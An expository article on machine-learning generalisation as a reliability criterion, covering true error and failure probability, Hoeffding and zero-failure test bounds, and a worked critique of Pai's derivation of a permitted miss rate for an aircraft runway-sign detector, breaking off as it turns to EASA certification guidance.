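# Generalisation to unseen inputs as the test of whether a learned model is reliable enough

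## Training error, true error and the long-run failure rate

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a model's ability to give the required response to inputs that played no part in building it. An algorithm adjusts a mathematical rule until it fits a finite set of examples, and people then apply the rule to photographs, patients, sentences or stretches of road that were not in that set. A lookup table would be enough to repeat the examples. A learned model is valuable because it can also respond correctly to other inputs, but using it is risky because some of those responses may be wrong.

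Engineers and regulators therefore need a way to decide whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job. A common criterion is that, over a long run of use, the share of inputs that get a wrong response stays below a limit fixed in advance. This criterion connects the true error of a model, a concept from statistical learning theory, with failure probability, a concept from reliability engineering. The two fields developed largely separately, but the two quantities are equal under conditions described below. Most of the practical difficulty arises because nobody can observe this number directly.

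### One small classifier

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) introduces the subject with the example of a university that wants to use a student's marks on five home assignments to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. One simple method, nearest neighbours, finds the K former students whose five marks are closest to the new student's and predicts whichever result most of them got. Whoever uses the method has to choose K.

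Suppose the university has records of 600 former students (these numbers are invented) and splits them at random into three sets. The first 400 are the fitting data, among which the method looks for neighbours. Another 100 are development data, which many textbooks call validation data. The university tries K = 1, 3, 5 and so on, and keeps the value that makes the fewest mistakes on these records. The last 100 are test data, which the university doesn't use until it has finished fitting the method and choosing K.

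For a finished model f, an input x and its correct response y, the score w(x, y) is 1 if the prediction f(x) differs from y and 0 if it matches. This convention is known as zero-one loss.

| Term | Formula | Can anyone compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | (1/n) Σ w(x, y), summed over the n fitting examples | Yes |
| Test error | (1/m) Σ w(x, y), summed over the m test examples | Yes |
| True error, R(f) | The expected value of w(x, y) for a new pair (x, y), as pairs occur in use | No, only estimate or bound it |
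| Generalisation gap | R(f) − training error | No; test error − training error is an estimate |

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses "generalisation error" and "true error" for the same quantity, which others call "population risk". The generalisation gap, despite its similar name, is a difference between two errors.

Suppose the university chooses K = 7, and the model gets 32 of the 400 fitting examples and 14 of the 100 test examples wrong. The training error is 8% and the test error is 14%, so the estimated gap is 6 percentage points. The true error might be 11% or 19%.

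The training error can be zero even when a rule predicts poorly on new cases. With K = 1, each former student's closest neighbour in the pool is that same student, so the method returns the recorded result and the training error is always zero, provided no two students with identical marks had different results. It would be zero even if the marks had nothing to do with the exam. Seldin gives an example chosen to be hopeless, which is to predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the learner gets n random draws from them and may pick any rule that maps numbers to even or odd. Some rule fits the sample perfectly, so the training error is zero. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and for each of them the rule has an even chance of being wrong. The true error is therefore at least 1/2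 × 1/2, or 25%.

The development error has a milder form of the same defect. It is a fair estimate for each value of K on its own, but the lowest development error is optimistic because the K that achieved it was selected partly through luck on those 100 students. Test data can become biased in the same way. If the university is dissatisfied with its 14% test error, trains a neural network instead, sees 11% on the same test data and switches, it has used the test data to choose a model, and 11% is now an optimistic figure. Seldin advises setting aside fresh data until the final evaluation, or else correcting for the selection.

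### The same number from the engineer's side

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from aircraft safety assessment, where the natural quantity is a probability of failure. Count every incorrect response as a failure, and let inputs arrive endlessly, each with the frequency it has in use. The failure probability is the share of incorrect responses that this sequence settles down to. If P(x) is the probability of input x, and each input has one correct response, then w depends on x alone and

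failure probability = Σ w(x) P(x), summed over all inputs x.

Pai then proves that the true error is this same sum. The proof takes four short steps.

1. By definition, the true error is an expected value: multiply the score of each possible pair by that pair's probability, and add up. So R(f) = Σ w(x) P(x, y), over all pairs.
2. The score does not change with y, so group the pairs by input and take w(x) outside: R(f) = Σ w(x) × (Σ P(x, y) over y), with the outer sum over x.
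3. The inner sum collects the probabilities of every response that could accompany x. Together they make up the probability of x itself, P(x).
4. What remains is R(f) = Σ w(x) P(x), the failure probability.

Pai states the theorem for models that choose between two classes, but the four steps also work for more than two. The assumption that each input has one correct response is false in the exam example, since two students with identical marks can fare differently on the day. We can then define the failure rate over pairs (x, y), as the probability that f(x) differs from y. The equality still holds, but no model can bring the rate down to zero.

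The expected loss is a failure probability only under the zero-one loss, which counts every error equally. Seldin describes a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A sensible loss for that alarm charges 1,500 times as much for a missed fire as for a false alarm, and its expected value is a sum of money, not a probability. A failure probability, however, counts a burnt-down house and a wasted trip as one failure each. Anyone who sets a limit on the failure rate therefore has to say first which errors count, and probably has to set separate limits for different kinds of error.

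### How a deterministic model can have a failure probability

A trained model that no longer learns is an ordinary function. It always returns the same response to the same input, so it is either always right or always wrong on that input. This raises the question of what a probability of failure would describe.

Long before neural networks reached safety-critical equipment, software engineers argued over whether probability applies to failures caused by design mistakes. Reliability engineering traditionally called these failures systematic and separated them from random ones, such as a component wearing out. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) considers the distinction very misleading. The fault is systematic, since a program that failed on some input will fail on it again until somebody repairs the program. But people who depend on the program care about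 when it will fail, and nobody knows when a triggering input will next turn up. The randomness comes from the arrival of inputs, and it is just as real when flawless hardware runs flawed code as when a relay wears out.

So a failure probability depends on both the model and the stream of inputs it receives. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) describe that stream by what reliability engineers call the operational profile, which gives the kinds of input a program receives and the relative frequency of each. They told testers to pick test cases in proportion to those frequencies. If the program and its profile stay fixed, the expected number of failures grows in proportion to running time.

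The operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the exam predictor, it might be "students on this course who handed in all five assignments". The operational profile adds how often each pattern of marks occurs among those students. Pai counts a careful account of these frequencies as a key requirement when engineers define the domain. Suppose the predictor is wrong about every student who starts badly and finishes strongly, and right about everyone else. In the daytime course, 2 in 100 students follow that pattern, so the failure probability is 2%. In the evening course, where people come back to study after years away, 15 in 100 do, so the failure probability is 15%, even though the model and the operating domain are the same.

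Littlewood concludes that a software product's "reliability" is shorthand for its reliability in a particular environment, and that in 2000 engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Machine learning researchers call a difference between the inputs used to calculate error figures and the inputs in use distribution shift. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Mohseni and colleagues use a separate term, operational error, for the error rate after deployment, so that nobody assumes it equals the test error.

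### What a test set can establish

Leave shift aside for now and assume that the test examples come independently from the same distribution as future use. (Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed.) For a model that was already fixed when the test data came out of the locker, each test is then like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R(f). To estimate the true error is to estimate the bias of the coin, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading m tosses can be. With probability at least 1 − δ,

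R(f) ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

Here δ is the risk of being misled that the tester will accept. For the exam predictor, with m = 100 and δ = 5%, the margin is 12 percentage points, so from a test error of 14% the tester can conclude only that the true error is below about 26%, which is a weak guarantee. With 10,000 test students, the margin would shrink to 1.2 points. Because m is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many test students.

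The probability here refers to the draw of the test sample, because the true error of a fixed model is a fixed number. The inequality limits the chance that the sample makes the model look better than it is by more than the margin. Nothing in the data reveals when this has happened, so one can only make such samples rare. Seldin notes that a fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row, and that someone who watched this would have no way to guard against being misled.

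The same formula does not work for the training error, with the n fitting examples in place of the m test examples, even though n is usually larger than m. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows why. For any one fixed model, call a dataset bad if the model's error on it lies far from its true error. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that bad datasets are rare for each model. But a training algorithm uses the dataset to pick a model that does well on it, and the inequality does not rule out that every dataset is bad for the model picked from it. This happens with one nearest neighbour on the birthday task, where every sample gives a training error of zero and a model with a true error of at least 25%.

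There is a repair, and it works by insuring against the choice in advance. Suppose the algorithm selects from M candidate models, listed before anyone sees the data. Divide the allowed risk δ equally, so that each candidate gets δ/M, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each one separately. The chance that the sample misleads about at least one candidate cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is M × δ/M = δ. This step is the union bound. It gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all M candidates at once,

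R(f) ≤ training error + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n ).

Since the statement covers every candidate, it covers whichever one the algorithm returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the logarithm of the number of candidates as the penalty for searching among them, and the penalty is small for modest searches. With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.2 points for a single candidate, 1.9 points for a hundred, and 2.9 points for a million. The same correction gives a valid margin for the setting that scores best on the development data, where M is the number of settings tried, and for the better of two finished models compared on a test set, where M is 2.

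The margin becomes very large for rich families of models. On the birthday task, the candidates are all 2^(2n) possible rules, and the margin exceeds 83 percentage points whatever the sample size. That is consistent with a true error of at least 25%, but too wide to be useful. Bounds based only on counting the candidates are no more useful for large neural networks. Theorists have developed refined bounds for these networks, which matter to the European aviation rules described later.

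Cross-validation estimates error on unseen data by splitting the records into, say, ten parts and testing a model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, points out that the ten results are not independent, because the fitting sets overlap. Their average also describes models fitted to only part of the data, so it may differ from the error of the model fitted to all of it. In Gorriz's simulations with small samples and several sub-populations, the training error plus a sound correction sometimes gave a tighter valid bound than cross-validation did, because a small part can easily miss a minority group. This advantage disappeared once the samples were large enough.

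### When no test fails

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more tests than necessary when failures are rare, as they must be in safety work. This is because it has to hold for every possible error rate, including rates near 50%, where failure counts vary most. Using it to show a true error below 1 in 10,000 from a perfect test record would take about 150 million tests.

A direct argument does far better. Suppose the true error is p or worse. A single test then passes with probability at most 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability at most (1 − p)^n, which is smaller than e^(−pn). The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) use this inequality for models that fit their sample without a mistake. Now require that so bad a model would get through no more than 5% of the time. This means e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20, which is 2.996, and

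n ≈ 3/p.

About 3/p independent tests without a failure therefore support a failure probability below p at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), the surgeon Ernst Eypasch and colleagues recommended the same rule to doctors who had not yet seen a particular complication. If none of n patients has had the complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, for n above 30. For example, zero complications in 60 operations is compatible with a true rate of 5%.

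| Limit on the failure probability | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The rule needs 30,000 tests, compared with 150 million for Hoeffding's inequality, because it only has to rule out that a bad model happened to make no mistakes on the sample. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains for the same argument, this doesn't require estimating any model's error accurately.

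"95% confidence" means that a model with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being good. A developer who tests twenty bad models should expect about one to pass, and a safety report that includes only that one gives no evidence that it is reliable. The union bound corrects for this selection by raising the required number of test inputs to (ln M + 3)/p for a choice among M candidates, or about 7.6/p for a hundred.

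Direct testing becomes impractical at the bottom row of the table. Littlewood cites a requirement of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control. The same arithmetic, applied to hours, calls for about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous running. Failure-free experience is also weaker evidence about the future than people expect. By a simple Bayesian argument that Littlewood reports, a system that has run without failure for some number of hours has about an even chance of running that long again without failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 contains a table of this kind for software, in an informative (non-binding) annex, and that the standard itself recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by such tests.

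Even the failure rate in the middle row is hard to demonstrate, as the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain showed. The software responds to rare emergency demands, and the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 of them. According to Littlewood, testing was intensive, but the tests did not represent the demands the plant would make, so nobody could derive a failure rate from them. The experts agreed that all the evidence together supported a rate of 1 in 1,000. A re-examination of the safety case for the wider plant showed that this rate was enough. Statistical testing with about 46,000 demands took place after licensing.

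A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4.7/p tests instead of 3/p, which is a manageable increase. Repairing the program after a failure is more awkward, because the repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit to how bad that fault might be. Littlewood's conservative advice is therefore to treat the repaired program as a new one and start counting again from zero. This advice seems to apply with more force to a learned model, because retraining can change the whole model, whereas a programmer may change one line and leave the rest alone. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) observe in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the car industry's functional safety standard, that retraining may produce a structurally different model even on the same data, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

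### Long-run rates and finite use

Suppose the true error is known to be exactly 1 in 10,000 and an owner uses the model on 10,000 inputs. The expected number of failures is one, but Salay and colleagues warn against relying on that number, because the true error is based on an infinite set of samples and the error rate over a finite set may differ from it.

If a model fails on each input with probability 1 in 10,000, and an owner runs it on 10,000 independent inputs, the chance of no failures is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one is also about 37%, the chance of two or more is 26%, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. If a thousand owners each do this, about 370 will see no failures and call the model perfect, while about 80 will see at least three, even though the failure probability is the same for all of them. Across all 10 million inputs, the manufacturer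 can expect about 1,000 failures, give or take a few dozen. The long-run rate is therefore a much better guide to failures across the fleet than to the number one owner will see.

The assumption that failures are independent is often the weakest part of this calculation. A camera produces a stream of nearly identical pictures, and a deterministic model that gets one of them wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. Pai encounters this problem with a runway sign detector. Suppose failures come in runs of ten, while the long-run rate stays at 1 in 10,000. Runs then start about once in 100,000 inputs. The chance of getting through 10,000 inputs without any failure rises from 37% to about 90%, and the other 10% of owners mostly get ten wrong responses in a row. Whether this is better or worse than independent failures depends on the use. It is much worse for a brake that needs one correct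 response out of several, even though the failure probability per input is the same.

### What the criterion claims

In Pai's formulation, a model's generalisation is insufficient when its failure probability exceeds the requirement that follows from the safety objectives. In the notation above, with p* for the limit that belongs to the intended use, the model generalises insufficiently when

R(f) > p*.

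The highest acceptable failure rate depends on a judgement, made outside machine learning, about how much harm is tolerable. The same model can therefore be reliable enough to sort holiday photographs but not to steer a car.

When machine learning researchers say that a model generalises badly, they usually mean something different, that there is a large gap between its training error and its true error. Against a limit of 1% on true error, a model with a training error and a true error of 20% fails despite having no gap, while a model with a training error of zero and a true error of 0.1% passes despite having one. The criterion depends only on the model's error on the inputs that arrive in use, weighted by how often they arrive, and not on its performance on the examples it was fitted to.

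Since nobody can compute R(f), people in practice compare an upper bound on it with the limit, but a bound above the limit does not show whether the model meets it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a model has passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure. The zero-failure rule puts its failure probability below 6 in 10,000. The model may well meet the limit, but its failure probability could also be several times higher. Supporting the claim that it meets the limit would take another 25,000 tests without a failure.

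## A runway sign detector: from a safety objective to a permitted error

Civil aviation has an established way to set the limit p*. Engineers decide how often each kind of mishap may happen, then divide that allowance among the parts of the aircraft. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, worked out one neural network's share of such an allowance. The network is part of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. It detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport, and the system warns the crew when the aircraft comes close to one.

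Pai calculates that the network can be permitted to miss the sign in up to 12.4% of the images that show one, although the component it belongs to may overlook only 2 signs in 10,000. The calculation treats misses on successive images as independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, and the value of the derivation depends largely on how much this dependence changes the result.

### Software without a failure rate

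The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance document for large aeroplanes, links the severity of a failure to the highest average probability it may have. Engineers call these limits quantitative safety objectives.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
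| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives one explanation of the bottom figure. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 such failures to prevent. For none of them to happen in the fleet's lifetime, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours.

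Engineers calculate whether a hardware part meets its share of such a limit, but they don't do this for software. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, states that developing a program to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Instead, software gets more checking the more severe the effects of its failure would be. Rushby counts 66 objectives in the previous edition, DO-178B, for software that could cause a catastrophe, and 28 for software whose failure would be minor. The objectives include reviews, tests and records that trace each requirement to the code.

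Rushby points out that the objectives are about whether the program is correct, while the limits are about how often something fails, so it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should support a lower failure rate. One answer, which Rushby credits partly to Littlewood, is that the underlying claim is that the program has no faults. Each further check makes it more likely that no fault remains, and a program without faults meets any limit.

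That answer doesn't help with a sign detector, which everyone expects to get some images wrong. Pai therefore gives the network a failure probability, equal to its true error, and enters it in a fault tree. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a mishap to the combinations of events that could cause it, so that engineers can combine the events' probabilities. Recommended practice in aviation is to assign probabilities only to hardware failures. Pai follows this practice for the ordinary code in the braking controller and the warning system, which gets no probability, but includes the network's insufficient performance as an event with one.

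Pai defends the departure on the grounds that fault tree arithmetic works with any probability, and that the tree is used to set a requirement, not to prove that the network meets it. Both points seem right. Others are trying to make a similar connection. *AI Safety*, a European Rotorcraft Forum paper, links the performance metrics of a yes-or-no classifier to its failure modes. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply safety assessment at several levels to an AI system that helps align aircraft with the runway.

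### Sharing out the allowance

Pai starts from the figures in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which assessed a version of this system. That paper classed a malfunction of the warning as minor, because pilots still look out for the signs themselves and the system is there in case they are distracted.

A minor failure is allowed about once in 1,000 flight hours, or 4 times in 1,000 flights of four hours. The fault tree allots a tenth of this, 4 in 10,000 flights, to failures to recognise a No Entry sign. Because an average flight encounters two such signs, Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai describes this limit sometimes as per flight and sometimes as per taxi operation. The halving makes most sense if the limit applies to each approach to a sign, so the calculations below use it that way.

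The FAA does not require numerical proof for minor failures and regards current large aircraft as meeting that limit through ordinary industry practice. The example therefore demonstrates a method in a case where a regulator might not have asked for the number. How serious a failure is depends on what the aircraft does with the detections. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which describes an earlier sign detector, classes failures as minor when the system only informs the pilot, but assigns one of the two strictest development levels to a version that an autonomous aircraft uses to make decisions.

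Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which equated a missing warning with a loss of the warning function. A system that is switched on and in working order can still give no warning because the network did not recognise the sign, and learned components usually fail this way.

The revised tree also has a branch for false alarms, but Pai allocates the whole 2 in 10,000 to missed signs and leaves false alarms for later work. All the requirements that follow concern approaches where a sign is present, so a detector that also gave a warning on every taxiway without a sign could satisfy them. Pai concedes that the requirements are too optimistic until false alarms are included.

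### Six detections out of twelve

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Pilots need 3 seconds to react. At full speed, the aircraft therefore travels about 46 metres before they react and another 20 metres while braking. The system looks for signs from at most 85 metres away, so it has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect one in time to stop.

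The detection window contains 12 images. For each image, the network either detects the sign (a hit) or does not (a miss). A counting rule confirms the sign if there are at least 6 hits, in any order, so the component overlooks the sign if there are 7 or more misses.

Suppose that every image has the same chance p of a miss, independently of the others. The probability of one particular pattern with k misses is p^k (1 − p)^(12−k), and there are C(12, k) such patterns, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. Adding up the patterns that lead to failure gives

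probability of overlooking a sign = Σ C(12, k) p^k (1 − p)^(12−k), for k from 7 to 12.

For k = 7 and p = 0.1, this means 792 patterns, each with probability 0.1^7 × 0.9^5. The full sums are as follows.

| Misses among 12 images | Per 100,000 approaches, p = 0.1 | Per 100,000 approaches, p = 0.124 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.68 | 18.42 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 1.63 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10 or more | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
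| Total | 5.0 | 20.2 |

The objective allows 20 per 100,000, so p can be about 0.124. This becomes the limit on the network's true error, calculated over images that contain a No Entry sign. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, which leaves some room for a lucky test sample. (One of Pai's ten requirements also applies the 0.1 to the true miss probability, which would make the limit of 0.124 redundant. The figures fit together better if 0.1 is only the test limit.)

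The permitted error depends heavily on the counting rule. The network could miss about 17% of images if 5 hits were enough to confirm a sign, but only about 8% if 7 were needed. Requiring fewer hits would presumably also produce more false alarms, but the calculation does not penalise them.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose 5 hits and a permitted miss rate of 0.19. By Pai's account, they used a Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counts of rare events, but acknowledged that the binomial sum above is more precise. Pai considers their justification weak. Putting 0.19 and 5 hits into the binomial sum gives 4.0 overlooked signs in 10,000. This is the allowance per flight before Pai halved it, and so twice Pai's objective. Much of the gap between the two studies could therefore come from their different handling of the two signs per flight. Pai also connects the permitted miss rate to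 the true error and to a number of test samples.

If its misses are independent, even a mediocre detector could meet a very strict safety objective. Suppose a failure to recognise the sign were hazardous instead of minor, and the component's allowance shrank by the same factor of 10,000, to 2 in 100 million. Under the same rule of 6 hits in 12, the permitted miss rate would only fall from 12.4% to about 3%.

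### Where 26,393 comes from

The remaining question for the test is how many images it needs. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality in its two-sided form, which limits the chance that a measured error is too high or too low by more than a tolerance ε. The required number of samples is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²,

where δ is the accepted chance of a larger discrepancy. Pai takes half the distance between 0.124 and 0.1 as the tolerance, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ at 1 in 1,000. Then ln(2,000) = 7.601 and 2ε² = 0.000288. The quotient is 26,392.02, which rounds up to 26,393.

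If the network misses 10% of such a sample, the tester can conclude that its true error is probably no higher than 11.2%. If misses are independent, that corresponds to about 1 overlooked sign in 10,000, half the objective. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) had similarly proposed that engineers use a generalisation bound instead of the measured error in the hazard analysis.

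Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the two probabilities are largely unrelated, because the objective concerns each approach to a sign while δ concerns the single draw of the test sample. The sample size is also larger than necessary, as Pai notes, because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that the miss rate is near 10%. With the normal approximation, Pai's suggested alternative, about 7,000 independent images would give a similar assurance.

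Pai also says that the same procedure can determine the size of the training set, but it cannot, because training uses the sample to choose the network. Pai mentions the union bound, but the formula contains no term for the number of candidate networks (the 2 inside the logarithm accounts for the error deviating in two directions). With M candidates, the logarithm becomes ln(2M/δ). A small network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the formula would require about 77 billion training images. The figure of 26,393 is therefore defensible as the size of a test set, but it does not indicate how many training images the network needs.

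### Twelve pictures of the same sign

Twelve images taken in little more than a second of taxiing show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. Misses will therefore tend to occur in consecutive images, even though Pai's network does not use earlier images when it processes a new one.

In the extreme case, a detector misses all 12 images on one approach in ten and none on the others. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but it overlooks 1 sign in 10. If misses were independent, it would overlook about 5 in 100,000. The actual rate is 2,000 times this calculated rate and 500 times the objective.

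At the same miss rate of 0.1, the worst case is a detector that misses exactly 7 of the 12 images on 17% of approaches and none on the rest. Guaranteeing the objective for every pattern of misses would require a miss rate of at most 7/12 of 2 in 10,000, or about 1 in 8,600 images. If misses are independent, the permitted miss rate is about a thousand times higher.

Real detectors probably lie somewhere between these extremes, but a little clustering is enough to exceed the objective. Suppose that low sun affects 1 approach in 100, and that the network misses the sign in 60% of images on those approaches and 9.5% on all others. The average miss rate is still 10%. Even if misses within an approach are independent given the lighting, the component overlooks the sign on two thirds of the low-sun approaches. Overall it overlooks 67 signs in 10,000, which is 33 times the objective, and nearly all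 of these failures occur on the 1% of approaches with low sun.

(Differences within a window are less of a problem. The first images come from further away and are presumably harder, so the chance of a miss is not constant, as the formula assumes. With independent misses and the same average, this makes 7 misses less likely. If the network never missed the six nearest images, for example, 7 misses would be impossible.)

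*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports the concern with simulations in which a car follows another vehicle and sometimes fails to detect it. Whether the car avoided a collision depended much more on how long the gaps in detection lasted than on how often it detected the vehicle overall. If the gaps were short enough, even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision.

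The same issue arises wherever software combines successive images. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software loses track of a stopped car after 9 consecutive missed detections, and 5 more lead to a crash. If it misses the car in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in 9 given images in a row is one in a billion. If the misses all have one cause, such as an unusual paint colour, the chance could be close to one in ten.

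Aviation hardware has the same problem. Two pumps provide little protection if the same contaminated fuel stops both, and the FAA asks safety analysts to consider multiple failures with a common cause. The problem also occurs in software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recalls an experiment by Knight and Leveson, published in 1986, in which separately written programs were individually very reliable but failed together on substantially more tests than expected. In Pai's calculation, the 12 images are like 12 redundant components, and the binomial sum leaves out obvious common causes of failure such as low sun or a dirty lens.

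### How far Pai's reply goes

Pai raises this objection and answers that the independence assumption should be used only to set the requirements. Checking whether the component meets them must involve realistic, correlated data and cover all ten requirements. These include the original objective, so a detector with clustered misses should fail. The following table applies the requirements to the detector that misses everything on one approach in ten.

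| Pai's requirements | Limit | Does this detector meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, overlooked signs | Below 2 in 10,000 | No, it overlooks 1 in 10 |
| 3 and 4, the counting rule | Confirm at 6 hits, reject at 7 misses | Yes |
| 5 and 6, misses per image | At most 0.1 | Yes |
| 7, miss ratio | At most 0.187 | Yes on average, but not in every window |
| 8, true error | At most 0.124 | Yes |
| 9 and 10, misses in the test | At most 0.1 | Yes, unless the test sample is unlucky |

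The miss ratio in the seventh requirement is the expected share of misses in a window plus one standard deviation. If this limit applied to each window, it would allow only 2 misses in 12, and even a detector that missed independently at a rate of 0.1 would exceed it in 11% of windows. The limit therefore more plausibly applies to the average, but then it would not detect clustered misses either.

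So the reply is enough to protect the aircraft, if someone actually carries out the test against the first requirement. It is a weaker defence of the derivation, which was meant to turn a safety objective into a numerical target for the people training the network. A network can meet that target exactly while the component misses the objective by a factor of 500.

Pai also makes a stronger claim, that the requirements satisfy the objective "by construction" and represent the tolerable worst case, because random behaviour lies between that of a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. It does, but so do clustered misses, which can be far worse than random ones at the same average rate. The figure of 0.124 is better understood as a necessary condition for detectors whose misses are independent or cluster on some approaches. If the network's miss rate is higher, the component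 will almost certainly fail to meet its objective, but a lower rate does not guarantee that it will meet it.

Correlation also affects the test sample. The 26,393 images have to be independent, so a team cannot record 2,200 approaches and count all 12 images from each. To be safe, the team would take one image from each of 26,393 approaches, and even these are not fully independent if many show the same sign at the same airport on the same afternoon.

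With that many approaches, the team could test the objective directly. By the zero-failure rule, about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would support a rate below 2 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and about 34,500 would support it at the 99.9% confidence that Pai uses for the images. This test requires no assumption about how misses cluster within an approach. In the slides *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby considers random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, a range that includes this objective.

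The direct test is also hard to pass. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1 and truly independent misses would overlook only 5 signs in 100,000, but it would still have less than a 50% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure. A team would probably want to plan a larger test that tolerates a few failures. Direct testing becomes impractical for the hazardous and catastrophic categories, where a derivation from smaller parts would be most useful.

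*The missing link* (2021) offers a way to keep the derivation while accounting for common causes. Its safety case for perception in automated driving first divides drives by conditions that affect perception, such as weather, lighting or the surface of another car. For each condition, engineers estimate how often it occurs and how often a dangerous sequence of errors occurs under it. They then multiply the two and add up the results for all conditions, as in the low-sun calculation above.

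The step from single images to sequences can differ between conditions. The paper's example is a car that turns left after misjudging the position of an oncoming vehicle in several successive images. If rain causes the errors, it may be reasonable to treat them as independent. If the oncoming vehicle's reflective surface causes them, they will persist while that vehicle is in view. Applied to the runway, this approach would give a separate permitted miss rate for each condition, such as low sun, rain or a worn sign. It requires test images for each condition, and somebody must have identified the conditions that matter.

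### Abnormal images

Machine learning researchers usually treat robustness, meaning correct responses to disturbed or unusual inputs, separately from generalisation. Pai proposes counting failures of both kinds in the true error. If the operating domain properly includes abnormal images, such as those from a dirty lens, then a failure on one of them counts as an error. Pai would divide the limit of 0.124 between robustness failures and failures on ordinary unseen images. Pai compares this with conventional airborne software, where guidance treats a lack of robustness as a defect in the requirements.

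The idea is attractive because engineers could measure both parts the same way, as shares of images. Pai leaves the details to future work and has not yet applied the idea to the sign detector. The analysis of the detector assumes that the camera works and that preprocessing does not corrupt the images.

An error measured as a share of images gives little weight to rare conditions. Suppose the lens is dirty on 1 approach in 1,000 and the network then misses every image. This adds only 0.001 to the error, against a permitted 0.124, so it would hardly show up in the robustness part of the budget. But the component would then overlook 1 sign in 1,000, five times the objective, even if it made no mistakes with a clean lens. Counting robustness failures within the true error would therefore work better if the unit were the approach rather than the image. Deliberate tampering would still be a problem,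 since an attacker's images have no natural frequency to include in the sum.

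## European aviation rules: showing generalisation before approval

Pai chose to limit the sign detector's error with a statistical bound. Companies that want approval for a learned model in aviation in the European Union may have to supply such a bound. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. Under its published guidance, applicants should state in advance how far a model's true error can lie from its training error, and later check that bound on test data.

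The check is simple, but stating a useful bound in advance is very hard for a large neural network. Bounds based on the network's size allow for far worse behaviour than engineers observe. Much tighter bounds exist, but engineers can compute them only after training. The tightest recent ones for ordinary image classifiers also require held-out data, which engineers could have used to measure the error directly.

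### From two research projects to draft guidance

EASA developed its approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds software for autonomous flight. Their first joint project ended in March 2020 with a report on neural networks in safety-critical systems, which used camera-based landing guidance as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied a system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both projects.

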